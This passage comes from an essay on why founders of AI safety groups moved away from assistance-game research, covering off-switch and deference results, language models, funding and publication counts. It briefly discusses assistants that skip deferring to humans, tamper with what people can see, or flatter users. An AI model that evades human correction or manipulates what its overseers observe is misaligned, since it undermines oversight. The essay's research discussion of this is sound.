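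If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly and average 2. In general, if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can safely make all the decisions. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less under optimal play. A limited channel for messages can have the same effect.

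In the file example, acting alone raises the human's own expected reward, so the assistant isn't doing anything sinister. This is still a problem for people who wanted deference as a safeguard, because from outside they can't easily distinguish an assistant that skips the question for good reasons from one that is wrong.

Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main off-switch results also depend on human feedback carrying no penalty. In the earlier example, where a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, a robot that thinks the action good with probability p gains 10(1 − p) by asking someone who is always right. At 60 percent confidence, it will ask if the interruption reduces the payoff by less than 4, but at 95 percent the limit falls to 0.5.

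These objections are serious, and they could have driven the founders away from the assistance game. Carey's paper appeared before any of the four groups existed, and at least two founders knew the problem well. Critch and Krueger cite Carey in the corrigibility section of their 2020 agenda, and Gleave helped to find one of the conditions the theorem needs. But Critch's stated reason for working on other problems is that AI systems could endanger society even if each served its user well, and that doesn't depend on these objections.

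Gleave comes closer to fitting this explanation. In a 2023 post on vulnerable machine learning systems, FAR.AI objected to existing alignment proposals on safety grounds and gave this as a reason to study robustness, but the objection isn't specific to the assistance game and doesn't mention deference. Fisac's group presents the assistance game as a way to make robots corrigible in a 2026 paper, even though his safety filters don't rely on uncertainty about the goal, which might suggest doubts about deference.

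### Did language models change the subject?

Astral Codex Ten's essay points out that the usual way of training modern AI systems has no natural place for uncertainty about a person's goals. A designer of an assistance game lists possible goals and assigns each a probability, while a developer of a language model adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. RLHF was ready to use on such a model, and researchers who wanted to influence deployed systems had good reason to study its faults.

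The timing fits much of the groups' recent work. The MIT group's survey of RLHF dates from 2023, in 2025 Fisac's group published its method of rating chatbots in hindsight, and FAR.AI's many studies of safeguards came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The rise of language models doesn't explain the founders' first moves away from the assistance game. Critch's paper on machines with two owners dates from 2017 and Gleave's on adversarial policies from 2019, and FAR.AI's first major result was about Go. Language models explain which systems the groups now attack, audit and retrain better than they explain why the groups took up attacks and audits.

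Language models have also made the assistance game easier in one respect. The goals in Hadfield-Menell's shopping experiments are ordinary sentences, which no earlier technology could have proposed and compared. The plan that Laidlaw and colleagues sketch for training chatbots needs a language model to play the human. This explanation is therefore incomplete, because the same technology brought one of the game's inventors back to it.

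### Money and employers

The funding records give little support to the idea that donors turned against assistance games. AssistanceZero acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy to CHAI. The 2026 paper on learning algorithms acknowledges a gift for CHAI's work from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, and a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences also supported Hadfield-Menell's work on changing goals. Both funders also support FAR.AI, so they were willing to fund security research there as well as assistance games elsewhere.

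Funders may still have exerted subtler pressure. A donor may want different things from a nonprofit than from a university center, and FAR.AI's founders may have proposed what they thought would attract money. Rejected applications for work on assistance games would be better evidence, but funders seldom publish them.

Employers probably didn't cause the divergence at FAR.AI and Encultured AI, where the founders are in charge. Universities, however, generally expect junior faculty to build a reputation separate from their adviser's, and Russell's name is closely tied to the assistance game. That would give Hadfield-Menell and Fisac a reason to broaden their research, although neither seems to have said so.

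### What the founders were already working on

Earlier interests explain Critch's and Gleave's agendas very well. Critch was already working on problems involving several principals in his first year at CHAI, and Gleave worked on both rewards and adversarial attacks as a student. Their early papers don't explain why Critch turned to healthcare or why FAR.AI came to focus more on robustness than on rewards, but they do show that neither founder had an established program of work on assistance games to abandon.

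In June 2021, just before he started at MIT, Hadfield-Menell went on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, to discuss three of his papers: the original CIRL paper, "The Off-Switch Game" and "Inverse Reward Design". The assistance game was evidently still the work people wanted to ask him about.

A month earlier, Hadfield-Menell had given Imbue a broader interview, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021). The introduction describes his subject as AI that pursues the goals of "users, designers, and society in general". His latest paper at a major conference, according to the introduction, was *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which studies what happens when people can express their goals to a system only through imperfect proxies. In Imbue's transcript, he says his research had been about "how to provide normative information about AI system behavior". The interview also covered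 shallow metrics, manipulation, and how little say users have over what recommender systems show them.

His wider interest in society, which appears in his group's work on recommenders and oversight, predates MIT. He had also written about incomplete contracts in 2018. He hasn't given this interest as a reason for publishing less on assistance games, and it doesn't account for the group's work on attacks and interpretability, which Stephen Casper's influence better explains.

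Fisac's case is less clear. Two of the papers he co-wrote as a student, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* and *Learning Under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, are about human objectives. They can explain his return to assistance games but not his laboratory's interest in safety filters.

### The people who stayed

If leaving CHAI made no difference, the center's own research should have moved away from the assistance game at about the same rate as the former members' work. Some of it did move. Longterm Wiki's third-party summary of CHAI's news page lists work on flattery by AI systems, political neutrality, and systems that learn the wrong goal from their training. Russell also co-wrote the Go research. People who stayed were evidently drawn to language models and robustness too.

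But CHAI's researchers also kept publishing on the game itself. Since 2024 they have produced at least four formal uses of it: AssistanceZero, the partially observable off-switch game, the paper on learning algorithms, and a study by Scott Emmons and colleagues of assistants with an incentive to tamper with what people can see. In the same period, the groups at MIT and Princeton produced one each, and there are no known examples from FAR.AI or Encultured AI.

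Those counts are suggestive, but CHAI is much larger than any of the laboratories and has several senior researchers. A fair comparison would use the share of each group's papers, and nobody has graded all of CHAI's. CHAI's papers are also hard to separate from other groups' work, since its *Our Research* says that many of its publications are collaborations. Students who like assistance games may also choose to work with Russell, which would have kept the game in use longer at CHAI even if leaving changed nobody's mind.

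Following each founder through time avoids some of these problems. Critch made no formal use of the game before he founded Encultured AI and has made none since. Gleave's 2022 analysis with Freedman arguably counts as a formal use, but the game was never his main subject. Fisac used it formally in 2017 and again in 2026. Only Hadfield-Menell's use of the game clearly declined. He was first author of its two founding papers but has only one formal use of it at MIT. Much of that decline reflects a change in his job, from writing his own papers to running a laboratory in which other people write most of them.
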